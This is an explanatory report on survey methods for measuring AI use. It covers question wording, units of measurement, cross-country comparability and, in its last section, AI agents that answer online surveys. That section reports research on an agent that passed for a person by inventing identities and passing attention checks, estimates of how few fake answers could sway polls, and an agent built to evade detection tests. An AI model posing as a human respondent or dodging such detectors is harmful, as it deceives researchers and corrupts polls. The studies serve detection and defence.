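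The main European survey of firms had always asked a broader question. It covers 32 countries and asks whether a firm uses any of eight listed AI technologies for any business purpose. Only about 21% of AI-using firms in the European Union use it in production processes, while 35% use it in marketing and sales. Across European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it for production. The St. Louis Fed economists applied the European pattern to the American figures. The 7% of American firms that used AI in production in early 2025 would imply that 34% used it for some purpose, and the 10% in October 2025 would imply 45%. In response to the new American question, 17% of firms reported using AI.

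The October figure is the fairer comparison because it comes from just before the change, and it leaves a gap of 28 points unexplained. The European survey excludes firms with fewer than 10 employees, but excluding them from the American data too makes little difference to the gap. The economists suspect that a list of eight technologies reminds people of uses that a single general question does not, and they note that Census supplements with longer lists found higher rates. However, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the latest supplement 18% of firms used AI in a business function, hardly more than the single question found.

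The prediction may be wrong. If 10% of American firms used AI in production and 17% used it at all, then about 59% of the firms using AI used it in production, compared with 21% in the European Union. American respondents may have interpreted "producing goods or services" broadly, since an accountant who drafts a client's letter with ChatGPT is producing a service. If so, the old American question was broader than the European production item, and multiplying its result by five gives too high a figure.

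The Bureau has since changed the question again. The programmer Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that because of an executive order, it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly called AI, since 19 October 2026. The examples also changed, from machine learning and voice recognition in the 2025 version to marketing, coding, customer service and pricing.

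In Wallach and colleagues' terms, the 2025 revision changed the definition, while the 2026 revision changed only the instrument, since the Bureau still wants to count the same firms. The answers may still shift, because some owners may hesitate to say they use superintelligence, and the everyday examples may remind others of uses they had forgotten. Because both changes arrive together, their effects will be hard to separate. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's chart of the Census data, gives a rate of 24.6% for 21 September to 4 October, the last survey period before the switch.

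### A better question or an unbroken series

Changing the wording of a survey question makes it harder to tell how fast adoption is growing. Under the old wording, the rate rose by 3.9 points in the year to September 2025, a 68% increase. Under the 2025 wording, it rose by 7.3 points in about eleven months, from 17.3% to 24.6%, a 42% increase. Growth under the new wording looks faster in points and slower in percentage terms, partly because the question changed. Willison recalls a chart from September 2025 in which AI use by the largest firms seemed to be falling, from about 14% to 12%. The new series for those firms starts at about 30% and reaches 41%, so it can't show whether the dip in the old measure lasted.

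Keeping the old question would also have had a drawback. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* explains that the original wording focused on production rather than simple tasks like drafting emails. That made sense in 2023, when the Bureau wanted to count only substantial use. But several early papers took the low rates as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms, and economists puzzled over why so many workers used AI when so few employers did. The St. Louis Fed economists conclude that this contrast was mostly an illusion.

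The Census Bureau typically takes about five years to revise a question in its large household survey, running tests along the way, according to PRB, a population research organisation. This process did not prevent a break in the disability figures in 2008. Five years is also too long for questions about AI, because ChatGPT did not exist five years before the November 2025 change. The Census Bureau planned interviews to check whether its proposed AI questions measured "the underlying constructs of interest". Interviews can show that people misunderstand a question, but not how much a new wording will change the national figure.

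Randomly splitting respondents between the old and new wording can show how much the wording changes the answer. If the Bureau gave each version to half of one round's roughly 20,000 respondents, and 10% said yes to the old wording and 17% to the new, the margin of error on the seven-point difference would be about ±1 point, ignoring weights. Two weeks would be enough to link the two national series, though industry figures would take longer. The Bureau was right to replace the old question, given how much it missed, but an overlap like this would make it much easier to compare figures from before and after such a change.

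### Firms, workers and workforces

Allen's note compares three results from late 2025. In the Census survey, 18% of *firms* used AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks people "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", 41% of *workers* said yes. In a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, firms that had adopted AI employed 78% of the *workforce*.

All three could be true at once. For example, an economy might have 100 firms. Ninety-nine have 10 staff each, and 15 of these use AI. The last firm has 1,000 staff and also uses AI.

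- Share of firms that use AI: 16/100 = 16%
- Share of the workforce in those firms: (15 × 10 + 1,000) / (99 × 10 + 1,000) = 1,150/1,990 = 58%
- Share of workers who use AI, if 40% of the staff in those firms do and nobody else does: 460/1,990 = 23%

The real American economy is similarly lopsided. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of the workforce, and they are the most likely to use AI.

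Allen thinks differences in samples and units probably explain most of the gap between the surveys. Counting staff instead of firms certainly matters, but it explains only part of the gap between 18% and 78%. When Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census results by employment, the figure rose only to 32%. Without employment weights, the Atlanta survey's figure is still 69%, although large firms make up a far greater share of its sample than of the economy.

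The wording of the question explains some of the remaining 46-point gap. Executives saw a list of seven technologies, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning, and ticking any of them counted as AI use. If only text generation with language models counts, the figure falls from 78% to 54%. That is still 22 points above the employment-weighted Census figure, even though the Census question covers all kinds of AI.

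The rest may depend on who answers. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues ran the Atlanta survey and similar ones in three other countries. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), they argue that senior executives know what their firms use, while many of the people who fill in the Census form don't. Goldschlag is sceptical, citing an analysis of Census respondents in which seniority could account for only a modest difference. He adds that in small firms the leadership is more likely to answer the Census form. About 10% to 11% of Census respondents choose "do not know", and even if all of their firms used AI, the Census rate of AI use would stay below 30%.

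Surveys that ask similar questions can still get very different answers. McKinsey found that 88% of organisations used AI in at least one business function in 2025, while the Census Bureau asked a similar question and got 17%. Yotzov and colleagues describe McKinsey's source as a paid internet survey and doubt that everyone who answers such surveys as an executive really is one. The payments company Ramp counts how many of its business customers pay for AI instead of asking them. The share was 48% in February 2026, but Ramp's customers are not typical businesses, and the count leaves out free tools.

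The unit being measured can also change when people quote the results. Yotzov and colleagues present the 78% as a share of American firms, while Allen presents it as a share of the workforce. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) opens by reporting that 57% of Americans have used AI tools, but the survey asked whether anyone in the respondent's household had used AI in the past two months. In a family of four where only the teenage daughter uses a chatbot, both parents would count towards the 57%.

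### How much use is enough

Researchers who survey individuals still have to decide how often someone must use AI to count as a user. The answers below all come from Americans.

| What counted as use | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI for their job | Workers, November 2025 | 41% |
| The same, at least once last week | Workers, November 2025 | 35% |
| The same, daily last week | Workers, November 2025 | 12% |
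| A language model in the past week | Adults, May 2026 | 65% |
| AI on at least six days a week | Adults, March 2026 | 8% |
| AI on at least six days a week | Adults, August 2026 | 19% |

The first three rows come from the worker survey in Allen's note, and the fourth comes from *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026). The last two come from polling reported for Epoch AI in Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*. The table could support a headline saying that AI is a habit for the majority or for a fairly small minority. A researcher who wants to know whether AI erodes people's skills needs data from frequent users, because someone who tried a chatbot once can't tell us much about that.

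Pollsters' estimates of daily use at work also differ. Gallup put it at 8% of workers in mid-2025, a few months before the 12% estimate in the table. The Pew Research Center asks workers how much of their work is done with AI, and found that 21% used AI in their jobs in 2025. Someone who occasionally asks a chatbot to tidy up an email might well answer "yes" to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and "none" to Pew's question.

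### What people forget, overlook and hide

Respondents can only report the AI use they remember. The Census Bureau's regular question covers two weeks, and its supplement covers six months. A shorter period makes forgetting less likely but can miss a firm that uses AI once a quarter to prepare its accounts. The longer period includes that firm if the respondent remembers the use.

Respondents can only report AI use that they notice, and Goldschlag warns that people may not know when software makers have built AI into the specialised programs they use. A detailed definition can help, but it may also cover too much. The definition in the first Census supplement, from 2023, included "data analytics" and "text analytics", so a firm that had analysed its sales figures in the same way for years might have concluded that it used AI. The worker survey names ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples,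 which makes the question easy to understand but may not remind respondents of built-in AI.

*Social desirability bias* is the tendency to give whichever answer looks better, and Allen suspects that it has changed direction for questions about AI use. When chatbots were new and companies worried about security, employees had reason to keep quiet about using them. Executives may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Some users are still embarrassed, though. Rainie and Anderson found that 39% of language model users sometimes felt they were cheating, and those users may not be candid with a survey that asks about their job.

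Employers can't report AI use that their staff hide from them. In the imaginary economy of 100 firms, if one in ten of the 840 people at non-adopting firms secretly uses a chatbot, the share of workers using AI rises from 23% to 27%, but both firm-based figures stay the same. The latest Census supplement found a gap of this kind. Employees used AI for work tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms used it in a business function. Bonney and colleagues also found firms that had adopted AI but whose workers did not use it in their tasks.

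### Asking people what AI has done for them

Respondents find it harder to report AI's effects than its use, because they have to estimate what would have happened without it. The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment in the previous six months. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 94.6% answered "no change" in the winter of 2023–24 and 95.7% two years later. A manager knows how many people the firm employs but can only guess how many it would employ without AI. Managers are also more likely to remember dismissals than vacancies they never advertised. Goldschlag expects such answers to become less reliable as firms reorganise around AI and can no longer separate its effects from those of the reorganisation.

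The answer also depends on whom researchers ask. Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to executives and employees. American executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 1.2% over three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. These averages also depend on the values that the researchers later assigned to the answers. Respondents picked from broad categories, and the researchers counted a change of "more than 5%" as 7.5%. Executives in the four countries expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average, but the average would have been about 1.7% if the researchers had counted the top category as 10%.

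METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to improve on the usual productivity question by asking separately about speed and value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. *Speed* meant how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and *value* meant how much more useful their work had become to them, their team or their managers. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on which of three value questions METR asked.

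Gains in speed and gains in value can differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and works as before for the rest. The speed gain is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times. But the researcher would never have built the website without AI, so if it hardly matters, the value of the week's work has barely changed. METR (2026) found the same problem when it used transcripts to estimate the time that seven of its own staff had saved. It put the savings at 1.5 to 13 times on tasks done with AI, and treated these figures as a loose upper limit on the true gain.

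Asking about value is an improvement, but people find such questions hard to answer. METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed to produce last month's value without AI, and also what fraction of that value they would have produced without it. Someone who answers "two months" to the first question should answer "half" to the second. The respondents' answers were inconsistent, and the size of the discrepancy surprised METR.

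The sample is another reason for caution. METR recruited people through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed responded. People with strong views about AI may have been the most likely to finish a long survey about it. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew that software developers in METR's randomised trial in early 2025 had overestimated the time AI saved them by 40 percentage points on average. With an error that large, a developer who believes AI cut the time for a task by 20% may have taken 20% longer.

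Subtracting 40 points from the 2026 answers would be a mistake, because the trial involved 16 developers using older tools and measured time rather than value. But the trial does undermine one of the survey's reassuring results. Respondents recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, and METR notes that this fits the speed-up of roughly 32% that developers in the trial perceived at about that time. The trial found those perceptions far too optimistic, so the two sets of self-reports could both be wrong even though they agree.

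METR suggests that AI companies should ask managers or productivity researchers about employees' gains from AI, since they may be less biased than the employees. Managers may well have a better view of what a team's work is worth. But the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected larger productivity gains than employees did, so asking managers could make the estimates even more optimistic.

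## Comparing answers across countries and languages

Changing a few words in a survey question raised the estimate of AI use among American businesses by seven percentage points. A survey of many countries needs a separate sample for each one and usually several translations, and some respondents may never have heard of AI.

Surveys of the same country can produce very different results. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, found that 92% of respondents in India intentionally used AI tools at least every few months. Soon afterwards, Pew Research Center asked Indians whether they had heard or read anything about AI, and 46% had heard at least a little, 35% had heard nothing and 19% gave no answer (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *How People Around the World View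 AI*). People have to know about AI tools to use them intentionally, so even if everyone who gave no answer was a user, the true share of users could hardly have been above 65%.

The conflict goes beyond India. Poushter and colleagues found that people in richer countries had heard more about AI, with a correlation of 0.81 between income per person and the share who had heard a lot. Gillespie and colleagues found that more people used AI in emerging economies than in advanced ones (80% compared with 58%). Both findings could be true if a well-off minority in poorer countries uses AI heavily, since online surveys reach that minority most easily.

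### Why a world figure is hard to get

The two surveys recruited people in very different ways.

| | Pew Research Center | University of Melbourne and KPMG |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 25, not including China | 47, including China |
| Dates | January to June 2025 | November 2024 to January 2025 |
| Sample | 28,333 adults outside the United States, plus two surveys of 3,605 and 5,023 Americans | 48,340 adults, about 1,000 per country |
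| Method | Phone in 13 countries, in person in 10, probability panels in Australia and the United States | Online panels everywhere |

In the online survey, 87% of the Indian respondents and 78% of the Nigerian ones had university degrees. Only about 80 respondents represented Indians with no education beyond secondary school. The survey also had too few people over 65 in eight countries, and its respondents in China, Egypt and Nigeria were more urban than the population. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge these gaps, and report that the differences between countries remained after they adjusted for age and education. But this adjustment can't add people who are offline to the sample, and 92% is still not a believable figure for India as a whole.

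Interviewing people at home reaches those without internet access, but it requires a good sampling frame. Survey teams usually draw areas at random from census data, then households within each area, then one adult in each household. When Pew surveyed India and Nigeria in early 2025, the two countries' last censuses dated from 2011 and 2006, so the samples could easily have underrepresented fast-growing suburbs.

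Response rates also differ between countries. The methods page of Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* gives a cumulative response rate of 3% for the American surveys, which accounts for everyone lost since the first invitation to join the panel. In-person surveys in poorer countries usually have much higher response rates. Part of any difference between Americans' and Kenyans' answers may therefore come from comparing the few Americans who answer surveys with Kenyans in general.

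Some places are closed to interviewers. Pew Research Center's *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (2026), a 36-country survey that was not about AI, covered Palestinians in the West Bank and East Jerusalem but not in Gaza. Elsewhere, researchers can run a survey but have to omit parts of it. Gillespie and colleagues offered only "man" and "woman" as gender options in China, Egypt, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates because of cultural sensitivities.

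People may also answer cautiously when a question touches on their government. Respondents in China rated their country's AI safeguards at 5.2 out of 7, compared with 3.4 in the United States. Some of the Chinese respondents may have been wary of criticising the state, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Indians and Nigerians, who can criticise their governments more freely, gave ratings of 5.3 and 5.2.

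Researchers have to decide how to combine national figures. Gillespie and colleagues report that 66% of people use AI regularly, which is the plain average of 47 national figures, so Estonia, with fewer than 1.5 million people, counts as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Pew reports the median country, which also gives each country equal weight. Weighting by population can change the result considerably. For example, 14% of Indians and 53% of Japanese had heard a lot about AI. The plain average of the two countries is 33.5%, but weighting by population gives about 17%.

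Headlines about "global" use usually omit this choice. Research World's *Trusting the Machine, Fearing the Consequences* (2026) reports global adoption of 74%, up from 62% a year earlier, based on nearly 40,000 interviews in 44 countries. Changes in which countries are surveyed can also produce a false trend. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the countries in polling company Ipsos's yearly AI survey have changed over time.

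The broadest attempt so far is Gallup's World Poll, which is asking about AI in more than 140 countries in 2026, in partnership with Microsoft. It will fill many of the gaps in country coverage, but Anthropic's interviews in 159 countries show that covering many countries doesn't make a sample representative.

### Does the question work the same way everywhere?

Even with perfect samples, the answers may not be comparable. *Measurement invariance* is the property that a question works the same way in different groups. Researchers usually test for it when they have several questions about one construct, such as trust in AI. They assume that each answer depends on the person's trust as follows:

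answer = τ + λ × trust + error

The *loading*, λ, is how much the answer changes with trust. The *intercept*, τ, is the answer people would give at zero trust. The usual test has three steps, each stricter than the one before.

| Step | What must be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural invariance | Which questions belong to which construct | The general structure of people's attitudes, but no scores |
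| Metric invariance | The loadings as well | How trust relates to other things, such as AI use |
| Scalar invariance | The intercepts as well | Average levels of trust |

Suppose people in two countries have the same level of trust, 3, and the loading is 1 in both. If the intercept is 1 in the first country and 2 in the second, their average answers will be 4 and 5, and the second country will wrongly seem more trusting. If instead the loading is 1 in the first country and 0.5 in the second, a two-point rise in trust will raise answers by two points in the first but only one in the second.

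To run the test, researchers fit the model to all the countries at once. They force the loadings to be equal across countries, then the intercepts, and check at each step whether the model fits the data noticeably worse. If one country averages 4, 4 and 4 on three questions and another averages 4, 4 and 5, the third question probably works differently in the second country. Researchers can let that question's intercept differ between the countries and compare them on the other two questions.

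But if the second country averages 5, 5 and 5, the test will detect no problem. People there may have more trust, or they may rate everything higher, and the data fit both explanations equally well. So a set of questions can pass all three steps and still give a misleading comparison.

Pew's researchers asked only one question about how AI makes people feel, so nobody can run this test on it. Gillespie and colleagues measured trust with seven questions. They report that their scales are reliable, meaning that answers to the questions within a scale are closely correlated, but they don't mention a test of invariance in their method notes. The answers could be closely correlated in every country even if the questions' intercepts differed between countries, so reliability doesn't establish invariance. Their finding that 57% of people in emerging economies trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced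 ones, therefore depends on invariance that they don't report testing.

### Translation, unfamiliar ideas and habits of answering

Gillespie and colleagues checked their translations using *back-translation*. One translator puts the questionnaire into Turkish, for example, a second translates it back into English, and the team compares the two English versions. This catches plain mistakes but can miss a word whose correct translation has different associations. Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Surveys Considered Harmful?*. When they tried out a survey that asked for a "story" about AI, they learned that in Japan the word could suggest either real events or gossip. A back-translator would probably have returned "story", so the two English versions would have matched.

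The idea of AI may also be new to people. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, explain that a question that is clear in one country may confuse people in another, because awareness of AI varies so much. Pew's interviewers therefore began with a short definition of AI as something designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech. A definition helps people answer, but those who had no opinion about AI before hearing it still won't have one.

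In Kenya, 49% of adults had heard nothing about AI, yet only 10% gave no answer when interviewers asked how its growing use made them feel. At least 39% of Kenyan adults reported a feeling about something that was new to them. In India, 89% of adults trusted their country to regulate AI effectively. At most 65% had heard of AI, so at least 24% trusted the country to regulate a technology they didn't know about. Those answers probably reflect confidence in the government more than any view of AI policy. Similarly, Poushter and colleagues found that people's trust in the United States, China or the EU to regulate AI closely followed their general opinion of that power.

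"Trust in AI" is a vague term, since someone may trust a system that reads X-rays and distrust one that sorts job applications. Gillespie and colleagues therefore randomly gave each respondent one of four descriptions: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and personnel decisions, or AI in general. Healthcare was the most trusted use in 42 of the 47 countries. This kind of result is safer than a ranking of countries because it compares answers within each country.

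*Response styles* are habits of answering that have little to do with the question. Some people tend to agree with any statement, and others prefer the ends of a scale or its middle. If one of these habits is more common in one country than in another, the result can look like a difference of opinion. In Pew's survey, 61% of South Koreans said they were equally concerned and excited about AI, compared with 38% of Americans. The difference may reflect real ambivalence or a preference for the middle option.

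A middle option can affect how countries rank. More Spaniards than Indonesians were mainly concerned about AI (39% against 32%), but more Indonesians chose the middle answer. Among people who took a side, the shares were 67% in Spain and 70% in Indonesia, so the difference nearly disappears.

Comparing answers to opposite questions can show where response style is a likely explanation for a difference between countries. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, Colombians rated both the benefits and the risks of AI higher than Japanese respondents did (3.9 against 3.1 out of 5 for benefits, and 3.8 against 3.1 for risks). On a direct question about whether the benefits outweighed the risks, the two countries were almost level, at 4.1 and 4.0 out of 7. Nigerians, by contrast, rated the benefits much higher than Finns did (4.1 against 2.8) but the risks slightly lower (3.2 against 3.4), so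 a general habit of giving high ratings can't explain the gap.

### Anchoring vignettes

An *anchoring vignette* is a short description of an imaginary person whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. Because everyone rates the same person, differences in these ratings show how differently people use the scale. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues introduced the method in 2004. In one of their examples, Chinese respondents rated their say in government higher than Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed once the researchers compared these self-ratings with ratings of the same vignettes.

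Suppose researchers ask people in two invented countries, Northland and Southland, how much they trust AI, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The researchers also describe two people. Ana asks a chatbot for recipes but checks anything important with a person. Ben follows a chatbot's advice about his savings without checking it. Four people answer in each country, rating their own trust at 2, 3, 3 and 4, an average of 3.

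Northlanders give Ana a 1 and Ben a 3. Southlanders use higher numbers for the same behaviour and give Ana a 3 and Ben a 5.

| Own rating | Position in Northland | Position in Southland |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Between Ana and Ben | Below Ana |
| 3 | Level with Ben | Level with Ana |
| 3 | Level with Ben | Level with Ana |
| 4 | Above Ben | Between Ana and Ben |

Three of the four Northlanders trust AI at least as much as Ben does, and none of the Southlanders do, so Northland is the more trusting country even though the average ratings are identical. In a real survey, people in the same country also rate the vignettes differently, so researchers compare each person's own rating with the ratings that person gave Ana and Ben. Some people will rate Ben below Ana, which makes their own position unclear.

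The method depends on two assumptions. The first is *response consistency*, which means that people use the scale the same way for themselves as for the imaginary people. It fails if, for example, they judge Ben strictly and themselves leniently. The second is *vignette equivalence*, which means that people everywhere understand a vignette as describing the same amount of the same thing. A story about someone who follows a chatbot's medical advice could easily break this assumption. Following the advice suggests a lot of trust in AI where people can easily see a doctor, but it may only suggest a lack of alternatives where the nearest doctor is a day's journey away.

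Vignettes also take up interview time, and neither Gillespie and colleagues nor Poushter and colleagues describe using them. Vignettes would be most useful for vague ideas such as trust, and much less useful for questions such as whether someone used a chatbot last week.

### Is a flawed survey better than none?

Tahaei and colleagues make the broader criticism that Western researchers decide what to ask. They ran a pilot survey with 282 people in Australia, Chile, Israel, the United Kingdom, the United States and South Africa, and used it to examine their own methods. They recruited people through Prolific and wrote the survey only in English, although some participants replied in other languages. They concluded that this had excluded people by design, and that they could easily have advertised the result as a survey "across six continents".

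Tahaei and colleagues also reviewed 44 papers that reported public surveys about AI. Only six had authors based in the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), and 11 had no author from the country under study. In 38 papers, the researchers didn't report testing their materials before collecting data. Tahaei and colleagues conclude that such surveys are vulnerable to Western knowledge, values and assumptions.

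The review is better evidence of a risk than of actual errors. It recorded where authors worked and what they reported, but didn't measure how much Western assumptions had changed their results. Some authors may have grown up in the countries they studied, as Tahaei and colleagues acknowledge, and some may have tested their questions without saying so. The review also left out work by organisations such as Pew and Gallup. Larger surveys can carry the same risk. Gillespie and colleagues tested their questionnaire on more than 1,500 people before using it in 47 countries, but everyone in the test lived in the United Kingdom, the United States or Australia.

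Tahaei and colleagues object to standard questions, even well-translated ones, because they can miss what matters locally. But invariance tests require the same questions everywhere. A survey can partly meet both needs with a shared core of questions, written with help from people in several countries, and a separate local section whose answers are not compared across countries.

Tahaei and colleagues say they don't want to discourage surveys altogether, and there is a good case for imperfect ones. Without Pew's survey, companies and governments would know even less about what Kenyans have heard about AI, and would probably make their decisions anyway. A flawed survey can also support some conclusions. For example, sampling and translation problems are unlikely to explain the gap between the 53% of Japanese and the 12% of Kenyans who had heard a lot about AI.

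A flawed survey can be worse than none if people trust its wrong answer and act on it. Tahaei and colleagues mention two British estimates of smoking among Bangladeshi women, 1% and 6%. A health service that saw only the 1% figure might decide that these women needed no help to quit. Similarly, a government that believed 92% of Indians used AI might move public services to a chatbot and shut out the many people who had never heard of one.

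### A national figure and a comparison between countries

*Generative AI in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that 93% of its 330 respondents used generative AI, but the respondents were self-selected, about 45% were students, and more than a quarter had studied information and communication technology. The survey by Gillespie and colleagues found a similar figure for Saudi Arabia, 88%. This agreement is weak support for a claim about the whole country, because that sample was also online and young, and 74% of it had degrees.

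*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries through Prolific, entirely in English. It found that 84% of South African respondents had used generative AI at work, compared with 55% of British respondents. It did not weight the samples, although 52% of the South Africans were under 30, compared with only 12% of the British.

The paper gives enough detail to estimate the effect of the samples' different ages. Across all countries, 77% of people under 30 used generative AI, compared with 56% of those over 60. If each age group used it at its overall rate, 72% of the South African sample and 66% of the British sample would be users. Age therefore accounts for only about 6 of the 29 percentage points between them. Differences in occupation don't explain the rest, since South Africans reported more use of AI of any kind in every profession.

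Weighting by age and profession would thus have left most of the gap, but there may still be no gap among public sector workers in general. Biased samples can still give a fair comparison if the bias is about the same size in both countries. The bias may be larger in the South African sample, because South Africans who take surveys in English on a British website may differ more from their colleagues than British participants do from theirs.

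## When AI answers the survey or conducts the interview

Many studies of AI use recruit participants through Prolific or similar websites, where people answer surveys alone at home. Researchers have long worried that some of these participants are careless or lie about who they are. Now they also have to ask whether a person gave the answers at all. AI can take the respondent's place in four ways:

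- A person takes the survey and asks a chatbot for help with some answers.
- Someone gives a survey link to an AI agent, a program that can operate a web browser by itself, and the agent completes the survey.
- An agent holds an account on a survey panel and answers survey after survey without the panel company noticing.
- Researchers openly use a model instead of human respondents.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, separated the three hidden forms because they thought a widely discussed paper had confused them.

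### An agent that passes for a person

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that took on a new invented identity for each run. He tested it on standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. Its other answers were also coherent; for example, the rent it reported rose with its invented income.

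Westwood then calculated how many such agents it would take to distort an election poll. He took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents. Adding between 10 and 52 answers, all favouring the same candidate, would have changed who was ahead.

So few are enough because a one-point lead in a poll of 1,500 people is only 15 people. If 735 support candidate A (49%), 720 support candidate B (48%) and 45 are undecided, 16 added answers for B put B ahead by 736 to 735.

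But the poll could not have shown who was ahead even without manipulation. The margin of error on the lead is about ±5 points, and if A truly led by one point, about a third of unmanipulated polls of this size would fail to show A ahead. Manipulation is more worrying across many polls, because averaging them tends to cancel out chance errors but not deliberate ones. Westwood simulated ten polls of 1,500 people, with just under 30 false answers added to each of five polls. This would shift the lead by about 2 points in each affected poll and 1 point in the average of all ten.

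Agents that only want the payment have no reason to favour a candidate, so they would usually distort a poll less. If a share c of the answers comes from AI, and the AI and human answers have averages of q and p, the error is:

error = c × (q − p)

If 1% of a survey's answers come from AI, the percentage who say "yes" to a question can be wrong by at most 1 percentage point, so the damage depends heavily on how common AI answers are.

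### How many agents are there?

Westwood ran his agent on surveys that he controlled. In their reply, Rothschild and colleagues accept that an agent can complete a survey when someone gives it a link, but point out that he never tested whether one could stay in a panel undetected. Panel companies such as Prolific check identities and compare each account's behaviour across many surveys. Rothschild and colleagues also object that Westwood withheld his code, so nobody else can check the results. The journal that published his paper rejected their reply. One author of the reply works for Prolific and another used to advise the company.

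Prolific also funded *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), which collected 5,200 responses from ten platforms and checked them for AI agents with a detector made by Prolific. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 sources, but 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

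The flagged responses were mostly inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while real chatbots given the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure of quality. Gordon and colleagues conclude that the detector had mostly found old-fashioned scripted bots. Some suspected bots are people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research on Mechanical Turk accounts with a history of poor data. When researchers showed the account holders pictures of objects such as an aubergine, 96% gave the Indian English names, which suggests that they were in India.

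The researchers first tested the detector on 124 surveys completed by people and 125 completed by agents, and it classified all of them correctly. This test alone can't rule out a false-positive rate of up to about 2.4%, because a detector with that rate would still have a 5% chance of producing no false alarms in 124 human surveys (0.976¹²⁴ ≈ 0.05). In the main study, however, that rate would have produced about 115 false alarms among 4,800 people, and the detector flagged fewer than 48 responses, so the false-positive rate there must have been lower.

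Missed agents are a bigger concern. The 125 agent surveys came from only five systems (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and Prolific's own agent), which completed 25 each. Prolific chose agents it already knew about, and someone committing fraud might well use a different one. Even if the five had been a random selection of all the agents in use, the same calculation would allow up to 45% of agent types to escape detection.

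Westwood declined an invitation to work on the study. He told Retraction Watch that Prolific has a financial stake in the outcome and that outsiders can't verify the results because the company hasn't given them access to its detector. Prolific does have a financial stake, since its chief executive promises customers twice the cost of any response that proves to be from an agent (Bradley 2026, *The AI agent debate in online research*). But Westwood's complaint about access is much like the one about his own missing code, and both tools could help cheats if they became public.

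Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) found higher rates in a more open study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on agents and on people who took the survey in person, kept the five that best separated the two groups, and used them on seven platforms.

| Source | Responses | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
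| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

The 2.4% in this table is a measured false-positive rate, and it matches the upper limit for Prolific's detector only by coincidence. If every AI response fails the tests, the true share of AI responses is:

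(share who fail − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate)

This gives 3.7% for Prolific and 39.5% for Mechanical Turk. With only 200 responses, though, Prolific's true share could be anywhere from zero to nearly 8%.

Some of the failures probably came from people. Zhang and colleagues note that someone at home who looks up an answer or pastes text could also fail. This may partly explain the contrast with *The Bots Have Arrived*, in which Robinson reports for CloudResearch that fully autonomous agents account for less than 0.1% of traffic on its platforms. CloudResearch, like Prolific, has a commercial reason to prefer a low figure.

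Zhang and colleagues also asked independent experts to build agents that could escape detection. The tests caught all six agents whose designers didn't know what the tests were. They never caught a seventh, whose designer knew the tests fully, but that agent cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. That cost would deter someone who wanted to earn money but not someone who wanted to sway a close poll, although that person would also need accounts that the panel had selected for the poll.

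Surveys with an open link are the easiest targets for AI-generated responses. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey shared through professional and social media networks. The researchers expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the number jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of them. Westwood thinks polls that select people by address or random phone number are probably immune, because an AI agent can't volunteer for them. Face-to-face interviews are even safer.

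### People who ask a chatbot for help

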